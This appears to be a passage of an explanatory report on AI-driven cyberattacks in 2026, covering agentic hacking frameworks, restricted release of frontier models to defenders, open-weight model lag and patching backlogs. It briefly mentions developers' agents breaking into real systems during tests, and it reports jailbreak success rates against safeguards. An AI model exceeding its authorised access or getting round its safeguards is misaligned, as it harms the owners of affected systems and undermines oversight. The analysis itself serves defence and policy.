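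A week later the US agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations (CISA, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, 2026). It would not say how many federal agencies the attacks had affected (Greig, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, 2026). Switzerland, Italy and Germany issued similar alerts (Otto, *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*, 2026).

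The FBI widened its warning on 5 December. *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (FBI, 2026) describes ARTEX as one example of a shift towards "largely automated cyberattacks". *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) explains that US agencies now use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" because of an executive order. The term does not mean that the tools are cleverer than people. The FBI named no victims or suspects and announced no arrests.

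According to ThreatRoundup, people still choose the targets of "largely automated" attacks and supervise them. Leaving aside the cases in which developers' own agents broke into real systems during tests, none of these reports clearly describes an attack that AI carried out without human direction.

### Familiar weaknesses

The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses exploited in these attacks were new, and that the agents ran hacking tools a typical attacker already had. CISA also concluded that the frameworks had not changed attackers' techniques or the vulnerabilities they targeted. But attackers can now do more work. According to Martin, the NCSC credits the frameworks with working faster than people, searching exhaustively, learning immediately from failed attempts and costing little to run.

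An AI agent that is no more skilled than the person it replaces can still find more weaknesses because it works faster. Suppose one company in 500 has left a working access key on the public internet. A person who can check five companies a day will need about 100 days, on average, to find one. An agent that checks 500 a day will find about one a day. The companies are no less secure than before, but many had unknowingly relied on nobody having the time to look. The NCSC similarly warns that an agent can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

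Attacking also suits AI because success is easy to recognise. Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief whose argument Martin summarises, points out that an exploit either works or does not. An agent can therefore try something, see the result and try again without asking anyone. A failed attempt usually does the attacker little harm, whereas a defender's mistaken change can shut down the system it was meant to protect.

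The same persistence makes the frameworks noisy. An agent that tries everything will set off alarms that a careful human intruder would avoid, which is why the NCSC considers the current activity easy to detect. But defenders may still fail to stop an attack they detect. Greig reports that ARTEX makes enough attempts to trigger defenders' sensors but works so fast that they struggle to keep up. An alert also does little for an organisation that has nobody to read it. More encouragingly, the NCSC found that standard good practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

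These findings cover only attacks that people noticed. An attacker who used a strong model to find a zero-day and exploited it quietly would be much less likely to appear in the NCSC's evidence. The finding that attackers used only familiar weaknesses is therefore reliable for cheap, easily detected frameworks, but not for attacks by well-funded states.

### How investigators can tell that AI was used

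A victim's records show which requests arrived and when, but not who or what sent them, so investigators look for behaviour typical of an AI agent. The FBI's December notice lists very fast decisions, quick retries of failed requests in an altered form, and immediate use of newly discovered passwords. Speed alone proves little, because ordinary scripts have scanned the internet at high speed for decades. A sensible response to an unexpected error is better evidence, since a simple script would normally repeat itself or stop.

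Software usually identifies itself when it contacts a website, and ARTEX may include its own name. But attackers can change this text, and the FBI warns that some replace it with reassuring words such as "authorized". The notice also lists 102 internet addresses linked to the activity. Cloud providers pass addresses from one customer to another, so an address that an attacker used in October may belong to a harmless business by December. The FBI therefore advises confirming that an address is still suspicious before blocking it (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*).

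The strongest evidence of how attackers use AI comes from their prompts and servers, which most victims can't see. An AI developer can read what a customer asked its model to do, and investigators who get access to an attacker's server can see which framework and model it was running.

### Why counts may be too low or too high

Several things lower the counts of AI-assisted attacks. When attackers use AI only to write malicious software, victims who find the software cannot reliably tell whether AI wrote it. Anthropic's data suggest that such preparation is the most common use, so investigators who look only at victims' networks probably miss most AI-assisted attacks. Developers cannot see what attackers do with open-weight models. Victims also have reasons to keep quiet. The Commission's spokesperson defended its silence by saying that publicity could make defensive measures less effective.

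Other factors also inflate the counts. In mid-November, Microsoft 365, several large US banks and the national air traffic system all had disruptions within a few days of the FBI's alert. No evidence linked any of the outages to ARTEX, according to Stanton (2026) in *What is ARTEX?*, though the timing made a connection natural to suspect. Security companies supply many of the reports and also sell protection against the attacks they describe. The term "AI-assisted" covers everything from a criminal who asked a chatbot to fix a script to an agent that ran most of a break-in.

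Counts of ARTEX control panels vary widely. In early November, researchers at the security company Censys found more than 1,600 exposed on the internet. ThreatRoundup reports another count of 8,427 between June and late November, about 90% of which first appeared after the developer had withdrawn the code. The second figure is probably higher because it includes every panel seen over almost six months. Neither figure measures the number of attackers, since researchers and authorised testers also run ARTEX and some attackers keep their panels hidden. Switzerland's cyber security agency has confirmed only five attacks involving AI agents. The panel counts show that ARTEX kept spreading after its developer withdrew the code, but not how many attacks it led to.

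The "marked rise" in the UK has a similar problem. If criminals switched from older tools to AI frameworks, the number of AI-assisted attacks would rise even if the total did not. Investigators who have learned the signs of an agent will also recognise more cases. Still, the rise is probably real, because it came soon after the release of ARTEX and agencies in several countries described the same pattern. Its size is unknown because the agencies used words such as "marked" and "numerous" instead of figures.

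### The NCSC's outlook to 2028

In 2025 the NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" make parts of a break-in more effective and efficient through 2027, and that attacks would become more frequent and intense as a result. Events in the autumn of 2026 fit that forecast well. The agency's newer assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, extends to 2028 and draws on classified intelligence and material from industry and academia.

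The NCSC thinks it "highly likely" that the UK's critical infrastructure will suffer a ransomware attack involving AI-powered malicious software by 2028, according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026). Ransomware locks up a victim's data until the victim pays. In British intelligence assessments, "highly likely" means roughly an 80 to 90% probability. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, named China as the country best placed to use AI against such targets, though China has repeatedly denied similar accusations. Horne also said on 3 November that there was a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months, which suggests that the NCSC expected the largest increase to come later.

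Criminals already attack essential services with ransomware, so a single case in which AI played some part would be enough to make the ransomware forecast true. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC also expects attackers to use AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in old technology at scale. The NCSC calls this only "likely", but the consequences could be wider, because many organisations that run old equipment could be hit at about the same time.

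## Restricted release and the time it gives defenders

Most of the attackers that agencies described in autumn 2026 used cheap models and old weaknesses. AI developers already had much stronger models, and since April some had been giving them to selected defenders first. This is meant to let people who maintain important software find and fix its flaws before criminals and hostile states have the same ability.

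The main example of restricted release is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. After finding that the model could build sophisticated exploits on its own, Anthropic kept it off general sale and announced on 7 April 2026 that selected organisations would get access through Project Glasswing. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that no developer the company knew of had safeguards strong enough for a general release. Later that month, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. LeoDex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public* reports that Fable 5 passes some requests about hacking to a weaker model, while the related Mythos 5 is for vetted security work.

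The defenders' window is the time between vetted defenders receiving an AI model and attackers being able to use an equally capable one without effective safeguards. Attackers can get that access by stealing a model, downloading one or bypassing its safeguards. The window closes once they have access, even if they don't attack anyone straight away.

### Project Glasswing

The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, and more than 40 other organisations got access. By 22 May they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, Anthropic reported. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an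 earlier version with an older Claude model, though it may have searched harder the second time.

Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of them and found that 91% were real and 62% were both real and serious. By then Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

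The backlog remained at the end of the summer. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 had reached Anthropic's public ledger and 202 were marked as fixed. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, emphasises that only 0.8% of the findings had been fixed. But most of the findings were still waiting for a person to check them, and the 202 fixes equal about 7% of the findings on the ledger. Anthropic's own dashboard listed 421 fixes, which would be about 15%, and Garrity could not reconcile the two counts.

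The model also seems to overrate the severity of its findings. Among the flaws in the ledger with severity ratings from both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier was already suspicious of the May figures, complaining that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic expected the public to trust it without details. The need to keep unfixed flaws secret doesn't explain why Anthropic's public counts disagree. The ledger is also a poor measure of the whole project, because companies such as Mozilla fix their own code. Anthropic's May update gave no total for how many of the partners' 10,000 flaws had been fixed.

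Schneier also denied that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, the restriction gave defenders a head start mainly in exploiting flaws, which is more useful to attackers.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many from sectors that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. It chose organisations that met its security requirements and whose software many others depend on. It estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The project then had about 200 members, but Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

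### OpenAI's trusted access

Anthropic picked its partners, whereas OpenAI mostly lets defenders apply. OpenAI described three levels of access for GPT-5.5. Ordinary users could get help with tasks such as reviewing and patching code. Verified defenders got looser safeguards for work such as analysing malicious software. A separate version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was for authorised attacks on a client's systems, including writing exploits, and had stricter checks on users.

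The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of security products. Individuals can apply if they are at least 18 and set up extra protection for their accounts. OpenAI then considers their identity, their intended use, the risk, and how much they could contribute to wider security. Companies and governments apply through their own routes. For GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for hacking, the company planned to start with a small group of testers and then extend the advanced abilities to approved Daybreak users.

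OpenAI's approach can reach a freelance researcher whom Anthropic would never have thought to invite, but it requires vetting many more people, some of whom may be lying. *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that OpenAI's checks will not prevent all misuse. Anthropic's small group is easier to check, but most defenders are left waiting for access. Anthropic has since moved some way towards OpenAI's approach with a verification programme that lifts certain safeguards for security professionals, through which it also plans to offer Mythos-class abilities.

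### How far behind open-weight models are

Attackers can download an open-weight model without applying for access, so the time that restricted release gives defenders depends heavily on how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, measured this by matching each new open-weight model with a closed model that performed about as well and comparing their release dates. Recent open-weight models matched closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with 6 to 10 months earlier through most of 2025.

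The lower figure comes from 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on them as the best closed models from February. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found it similar to a closed model from February. The higher figure comes from The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model from November 2025. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

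Both figures describe the best open-weight model available. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks but did worse on The Last Ones than a closed model that was seven months older and not the best of its time. However, AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly. They also cost less to run. A full-length run on the range cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models tested against them.

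AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight developers would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. AISI had measured the lag before open-weight developers had to match a jump of that size. Small, steady improvements may be easier to copy than a sudden large one.

### August to November 2026

Defenders got Mythos Preview in April 2026. If the lag does hold at 4 to 7 months, their head start would end between August and November. With the longer 2025 lag, it would end between October 2026 and February 2027. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

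This calculation applies less well to GPT-5.5, because OpenAI sold it to the public from the start. Only its safeguards gave defenders an advantage.

The first test of how long defenders had came early, when Moonshot, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by the 27th. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 runs and reached step 17 of 32 on average. In April, Mythos Preview had finished it in 3 of 10 runs and reached step 22 on average. The gap was wider for exploits. The best models got as far as running their own code on about 20 of the 41 browser flaws in ExploitBench, while K3 did so on none. Because K3 trailed on both tests, defenders still had time in July.

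Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and published the weights about two weeks later. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in warning people about open-weight models, but their test results support the claim. According to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Chance could easily explain a difference that small. If the two models are equally capable, the window for defenders lasted a little under five months.

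Other evidence suggests that GLM-5.3 had not quite caught up. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index of many hacking tests and places GLM-5.3 level with closed models from 6 to 7 months before August, in January or February, when Mythos Preview did not yet exist. In Z.ai's own results, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, while Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 scored 78.0% (eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, which was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model but still behind the leading closed models (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)).

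Even the 6-to-7-month lag in Epoch AI's less alarming estimate, counted from April, ends in October or November. So for writing exploits, the window had probably closed by early November or was about to. Whether it had closed for attacks on whole networks is harder to tell. The most direct check would be to run GLM-5.3 or a later open-weight model on The Last Ones with the same budget that Mythos Preview had. If the model finished at least three runs in ten, little of the April advantage would remain.

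Attacks are a slower and less reliable sign. By 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whose argument Blanco summarises, thinks this weakens the case for banning open-weight models. His point is reasonable against the most alarming predictions, but a month without a publicly attributed attack is weak evidence that the window was still open. Finding a strong open-weight model on an attacker's server, together with exploits for flaws that had no patch, would be good evidence that it had closed.

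Some defenders had less time than others. The organisations that joined Glasswing on 2 June had about 12 weeks before anyone could download GLM-5.3. Researchers conventionally give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before making it public, so a partner that reported a flaw in someone else's software on its first day could still have been waiting for the fix when the weights were released.

### What shortens or lengthens the window

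If someone steals a restricted model's weights, defenders immediately lose the extra time that restricted release gives them, at least against the thief. Getting into a system where the model already runs is easier than stealing the weights. In April Anthropic investigated how a group of users had got unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through a supplier's systems, according to The Week's *AI arms race*. Anthropic could at least cut off such users once it knew about them.

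Criminals can also reach the models through vetted users, who may sell their access or lose their passwords. A criminal who buys a verified account gets its looser safeguards too. OpenAI reduces this risk by requiring extra account security and, in its partner programme, by having security companies use the models on their customers' behalf, so that customers get the results without using the model themselves. Still, giving more defenders access gives criminals more people to bribe or deceive.

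Fake accounts can also help competitors catch up. According to Forkast, the White House accused Moonshot of secretly training on the answers of Anthropic's Fable model, and Anthropic had earlier complained of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Such copying may not transfer every ability equally, which The Decoder suggests could explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind on exploits. Fable passes some hacking requests to a weaker model, so anyone copying its answers would see less of its best hacking work.

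Jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, can give attackers the ability without any theft. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak requests, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten would have about a 59% chance of getting at least one past the model's refusals. The attacker would still have to get past OpenAI's filters and account monitoring. GLM-5.3 is much easier to jailbreak. Fasano and colleagues got around its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude.

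Open-weight developers can give defenders more time by delaying the release of a model's weights. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested the model and gave selected partners early access. Two weeks is a short time to fix anything, but the delay sets a precedent. Baptista and Chen quote a researcher who believed Z.ai was the first Chinese developer to give safety as a reason for such a delay.

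Moonshot tried to make the model itself less dangerous. Its engineers noticed that hacking ability rose as they trained Kimi K3.1 Pro, although they were not deliberately training it to hack. They removed security-related material from two stages of training but kept the general coding tasks. They then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as Linux, with the usual protections switched on. The model had the source code, a short hint and three attempts to run its own code. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that a version trained on all the material solved 90.5% of the tasks, while the released version solved 81%.

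The benefit was small compared with the speed of progress. Kimi K3 had scored 33.3% on the same test, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Without the removal, the score would have risen 57 points in the 14 weeks between the two releases, so the 9.5 points Moonshot gave up equal a little over two weeks of progress. This comparison is rough because scores rise more slowly as they approach 100%. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power could also try to train the missing skills back in.

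Moonshot's release rule may matter more than the removal. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. If every open-weight developer followed that rule, defenders would always have a minimum period to prepare, though a shorter one than AISI measured. But Moonshot's evidence is an in-house test that outsiders cannot check.

### Who gets access

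Critics object that vetted access favours large, rich and mostly American organisations. The launch list for Glasswing supports this objection, as does OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network*, where the partners include big security companies such as Cisco, Cloudflare and CrowdStrike. Banks and companies like these already have large security teams. VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* points out that open-source maintainers often have similar responsibilities without the staff.

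The developers can answer that a fix in Windows or Linux protects everyone who installs it, including a clinic that has never heard of Glasswing. With only a few months available, it makes sense to start with the most widely used code. To help smaller defenders, Anthropic also promised $4 million in donations to open-source organisations, and OpenAI committed $10 million in credits for teams that protect open-source software and critical infrastructure. Both sums are small next to the $100 million in credits that Anthropic set aside for Glasswing's members.

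That answer doesn't cover software that only one organisation uses, or mistakes in how an organisation has set up its own network. A safer browser doesn't help a regional water company when an attacker finds a password in its old billing system. Access to Mythos Preview wouldn't necessarily solve the company's problem either, because someone would still have to read the results and make the changes. Many of the organisations left out would probably benefit more from a few months of a skilled person's time than from the model.

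Moonshot argues that open-weight models help defenders check old code that rarely gets a security review, and organisations can run them without sending sensitive code to an American company. A hospital in Nairobi that is left out of restricted releases can use GLM-5.3 to test its own systems, but attackers get the model on the same day.

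## From finding a flaw to installing the fix

A head start helps defenders only if they use it to fix flaws. Several groups each have to complete a step before a newly found flaw is gone from a customer's machine. AI has made finding flaws much faster but has helped less with the later steps, so unfinished repairs are piling up.

### The steps of a repair

A repair starts when one of the maker's engineers, an outside researcher or, increasingly, an AI model reading the code and trying to break it finds the flaw. AI has sped up this step the most. Several members of Project Glasswing told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. In open-source software, Anthropic's models had flagged 23,019 possible flaws by late May and 37,966 by 2 November, according to Anthropic's (2026) dashboard.

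Somebody then has to check each finding, because it may turn out to be a harmless bug or nothing at all. Six outside security firms do most of this work for Anthropic's open-source findings. They reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is, and write a report for the software's maintainers. By November they had reviewed 6,376 findings, about one in six of the total, and confirmed 94.2% of those they reviewed. Anthropic says this human review limits the pace of the whole process. Software can take over some of the sorting. *When AI leaves the lab* describes a UK government pilot in which staff narrowed the search in advance and filtered out low-confidence findings so that reviewers could concentrate on the rest.

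A queue has also formed at the reporting stage, which should be quick. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers. Some of the others were probably known already, but Anthropic says many confirmed flaws are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. Another 3,225 findings went straight to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them. Delay is risky because other people, possibly including attackers, may find the same flaws. By September, Garrity had counted 18 flaws that somebody had fixed before Anthropic reported them.

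The maker has the usual 90 days to fix the flaw. If a patch comes sooner, the finder waits about 45 days after its release before publishing the details, to give users time to install it. The maker also has to read every report, including the bad ones. CIS's *Security Stagflation* attributes the closure of two bug-reporting programmes, run by curl and the security company HackerOne, to the backlog of reports.

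The maker's programmers write the patch, or volunteers do if the software is open-source. In May Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. The true average is probably longer, because most of the serious flaws it had reported were still unpatched, so the slowest repairs were not yet counted. Companies that repair their own code are much faster. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used one of its generally available models to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says this is largely because a company can change its own software straight away, while a volunteer has to deal with an outside finder and a formal disclosure process.

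Next, the maker tests the patch and releases it, often together with many others. Microsoft releases a batch once a month. It fixed 570 flaws in July and about 620 in August, according to figures quoted in *Microsoft's Patching* (Schneier, 2026). It fixed 973 in September (Greig, 2026, *Microsoft posts nearly 1,000 bugs for Patch Tuesday*) and 1,413 in October (Harper, 2026, *Microsoft's October Patch Tuesday Squashes 1,413 Bugs As AI Supercharges Security Hardening*). The October release was the company's largest ever, and *Microsoft Breaks Patch Tuesday Record Again with 1400+ CVEs* (Muncaster, 2026) gives roughly the same total. Attackers were already using two of the September flaws. One of them was in the component that installs Windows updates, which administrators would need to fix the flaw.

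Finally, whoever runs the software has to install the patch. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, has the best recent data on how long that takes. Attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 31% of breaches and by abusing login details in 13%. This is the first time in the report's 19-year history that stolen credentials have not ranked first, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026).

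Verizon also found that in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% the year before. These flaws are the most urgent to fix. The median time to fully fix one rose from 32 days to 43.

Organisations may have done as much work as the year before, because the median organisation had 50% more of these flaws to patch. An organisation that fixed 38 of 100 flaws one year and 26% of 150 the next would have fixed 39 in the second year, almost the same number. The calculation is rough because it combines a median with an overall share. Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon’s 2026 DBIR* (2026) goes further and concludes that organisations patched more and still fell behind.

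Verizon's data end in late 2025, before Mythos Preview and Microsoft's record releases, so they can't show how organisations are coping with the extra patches of 2026. Some of the data on exploitation and patching came from Tenable, which names itself as a contributor in its *Vulnerability Watch* (2026). Tenable has an interest in the subject because it sells tools for finding unpatched machines.

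Fixes are slow even when nobody has to wait for a patch. Verizon examined outside suppliers' cloud accounts and found that the suppliers took almost eight months to correct half of the weak passwords and wrongly set permissions.

### How a backlog grows

When people find flaws faster than others can fix them, the queue of unfixed flaws grows by the difference each month. If maintainers receive *R* reports a month and fix *F*, a queue that starts at *Q* will hold *Q* + (*R* − *F*) × *t* after *t* months.

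Anthropic's dashboard provides real figures for this calculation. A contributor to a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) copied the dashboard's totals for 22 May, and the latest totals are from 2 November, almost five and a half months later.

| Open-source flaws found by Anthropic's models | 22 May | 2 November | Average monthly increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | about 650 |
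| Patched | 97 | 629 | about 100 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 | about 550 |

The queue roughly tripled. If Anthropic stopped sending reports, maintainers would need almost four more years to clear the queue at their average pace since May. If reports kept coming at the same rate, maintainers would have to work more than six times as fast to stop the queue from growing.

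The real position is probably somewhat better than the table shows. Some of the reports that went straight to maintainers are false alarms, which somebody has to close but not fix. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without telling anyone, and many of the reports are recent. The share of reported flaws that have a patch has also doubled, from 6% to 12%. But the table leaves out a larger backlog of roughly 28,000 findings by the models that had gone neither to an outside reviewer nor straight to a maintainer. The table also counts a flaw as patched once a fix is available, even if few users have installed it.

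Microsoft's monthly fixes rose about two and a half times between July and October, which shows that a company with paid staff can speed up a great deal. Its customers then have to install those fixes. Makers bundle patches, so an administrator doesn't have to install 1,413 of them one by one, but a bigger bundle changes more things that might break.

### Exposure

A long repair is most dangerous when an attacker already has a working exploit. If the exploit is ready on day *X* and the user installs the fix on day *I*, the user's exposure is *I* − *X* days, or zero if the installation comes first.

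Suppose a software maker releases a patch on day 0 and a dental practice installs it on day 30. If attackers need until day 25 to build an exploit, the practice is exposed for 5 days. If AI helps them finish on day 2, the practice is exposed for 28 days, more than five times as long, even though it installed the patch on the same day.

Installing the patch ten days earlier would have removed all the exposure in the slow case but still left 18 days in the fast one. Patching quickly is not enough against a zero-day. If attackers had the exploit a week before the patch came out, the practice would have been exposed for that week however quickly it installed the patch.

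This is why deadlines for urgent patches have become so short. According to *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), a CISA directive calls for the most dangerous flaws to be fixed within as little as three days. If an exploit were ready on day 2, a practice that met that deadline would be exposed for one day. Verizon's median of 43 days is far longer than the three-day deadline.

Exposure measures opportunity, so an exposed organisation may never be attacked, and a compensating control can protect it in the meantime.

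### How soon attackers have an exploit

Published figures for the time to exploit range from −7 days to 80, mainly because companies measure from different starting points and count different flaws. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, measures from the release of the patch. Its estimated mean for 2025 was −7 days, or a week before the patch, according to Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives earlier figures of 63 days for 2018 and −1 for 2024. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, measures from the day a flaw appears in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities to the first evidence of exploitation.

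| Source | What it measured | Result | What the company sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Mean time from patch to exploitation | −7 days in 2025 | Cloud and security services |
| Garrity | Median time from publication to evidence of exploitation | 80 days in the first half of 2026, 120 in 2025 | Data on vulnerabilities and exploits |
| Garrity | Share of exploited flaws that attackers used by publication day | 23% in the first half of 2026, 29% in 2025 | Data on vulnerabilities and exploits |

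The mean can be −7 days even if attackers usually exploit flaws after the patch. If they exploit nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it, the mean is −7, although users could have protected themselves against nine of the ten by patching within five days. Garrity's median is less sensitive to such extremes, and it suggests that exploitation is much slower, though speeding up. It also covers only flaws that somebody exploited. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck added 1.4 exploited flaws to its list for every 100 newly published ones.

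#### The 88% figure

In its *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026), CrowdStrike measured how quickly attackers exploited flaws after the release of a proof of concept, which is sample code showing that an exploit works. Of the exploitation it observed between January and June 2026, 88% took place within 48 hours of the code's release. In August 2026 a broader version of this finding began to circulate, that attackers start using 88% of public exploits within 48 hours.

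CrowdStrike's figure measures how quickly attackers exploit the flaws they choose, but not how many they choose. If researchers published 100 exploits and attackers used ten of them, mostly in the first two days, the figure could be 88% even though attackers had ignored the other 90.

It may also exaggerate their speed. CrowdStrike's period ended on 30 June, so attacks in July with an exploit from early June would not count. Some early activity is also harmless. After a researcher published an exploit for a Linux flaw called CopyFail on 29 April, CrowdStrike classed about 94% of the events it saw in the first 24 hours as testing. If the 88% includes tests like these, it is a poor measure of attacks.

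CrowdStrike sells software that monitors customers' machines, a service in which its staff hunt for intruders, and a product for deciding which flaws to fix first. Its report recommends all three as answers to the shrinking window. This commercial interest is a reason to read the headline number carefully, though the cases behind it are detailed. The makers of React, a popular toolkit for building websites, disclosed and patched a serious flaw on 3 December 2025. Two groups linked to China were exploiting it within a day, and CrowdStrike followed up more than 800 leads at over 80 victims in four days. A group linked to Belarus used CopyFail to attack a Ukrainian government body just over 20 hours after the exploit came out, when many versions of Linux, including Ubuntu, did not yet have a patch.

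The React attacks came four months before Mythos Preview. CrowdStrike (2026) acknowledges that fast exploitation is older than frontier AI, but expects AI to shorten the time to exploitation further. So far, Garrity's data show no increase in the number of flaws exploited quickly. Attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, which Garrity considers in line with 194 for 2025 and 196 for 2024.

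Together, these figures are good evidence that an organisation with a well-publicised flaw on an internet-facing machine has a day or two to act, but weak evidence that attackers are as quick to use the thousands of other flaws that makers now patch. So an organisation that can't install every fix at once should start with the flaws attackers are already using and the machines attackers can reach.

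### Systems that have to wait

Some organisations couldn't patch in two days even with plenty of staff. In the simplest case, their equipment is so old that its maker no longer issues patches, so it stays exposed to a newly found flaw until somebody replaces it. CISA issued a separate directive in 2026 about unsupported edge devices, such as gateways and routers, that sit between a network and the internet. Google Cloud points out that spies like these devices because they usually can't run the security software that would detect an intruder.

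*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, singles out the old control systems in water and electricity supply as a weak part of the country's defences. These systems often control physical equipment, so stopping them to install a patch stops the service. Suppose a waterworks can restart its pump controller only during a maintenance shutdown each March. A patch that arrives in April has to wait 11 months. If an exploit is ready two days after the patch arrives, the waterworks will be exposed for nearly all of that time, however diligent its engineers are.

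Ordinary servers can have the same problem in a milder form. CopyFail was a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the system. CrowdStrike notes that organisations often run important services on old versions of Linux because they worry that patching and restarting the kernel might cause problems.

Safety certification can also delay a patch, as it did for the imaginary hospital's scanners. Regulators or manufacturers approve a machine with a particular version of its software, so somebody may have to repeat the safety tests after a patch. This caution is reasonable because a faulty patch could injure people, but attackers can exploit the flaw during the tests. AI could help engineers run the tests, but it can't take legal responsibility for the results.

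Slow fixes to volunteer-maintained code delay everyone who uses it. A company that can install patches within an hour still has to wait for one if the flaw is in a library whose only maintainer has a day job and 40 unread reports. More AI-written reports would make this worse unless they came with patches and someone trustworthy had time to review those patches. Anthropic has partnered with a project that helps maintainers sort reports, and CSIS wants Congress to pay for some of the work.

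### Who gains from AI

Dave Chismon of the NCSC thinks attackers can delegate work to AI much more freely than defenders can. In Martin's account, Chismon starts from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' are political. An attacker's agent can check whether an exploit worked, but defensive work often has no clear sign of success, and a patch that takes down the company's remote access can cause the same disruption as an attack. Because the possible damage is so great, a person has to weigh each change and take responsibility for it, which limits the work to human speed.

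The NCSC suggests judging each automated action by its reach, its impact, how critical the system is, how predictable the result is, and whether somebody can undo it. By those tests, an organisation could let an AI agent restart one employee's laptop overnight to finish an update, but should be much more reluctant to let it rewrite a hospital's firewall rules. Chismon recommends starting with low-risk jobs, such as summarising threat intelligence for human analysts, and regards safe autonomous defence as an unsolved problem.

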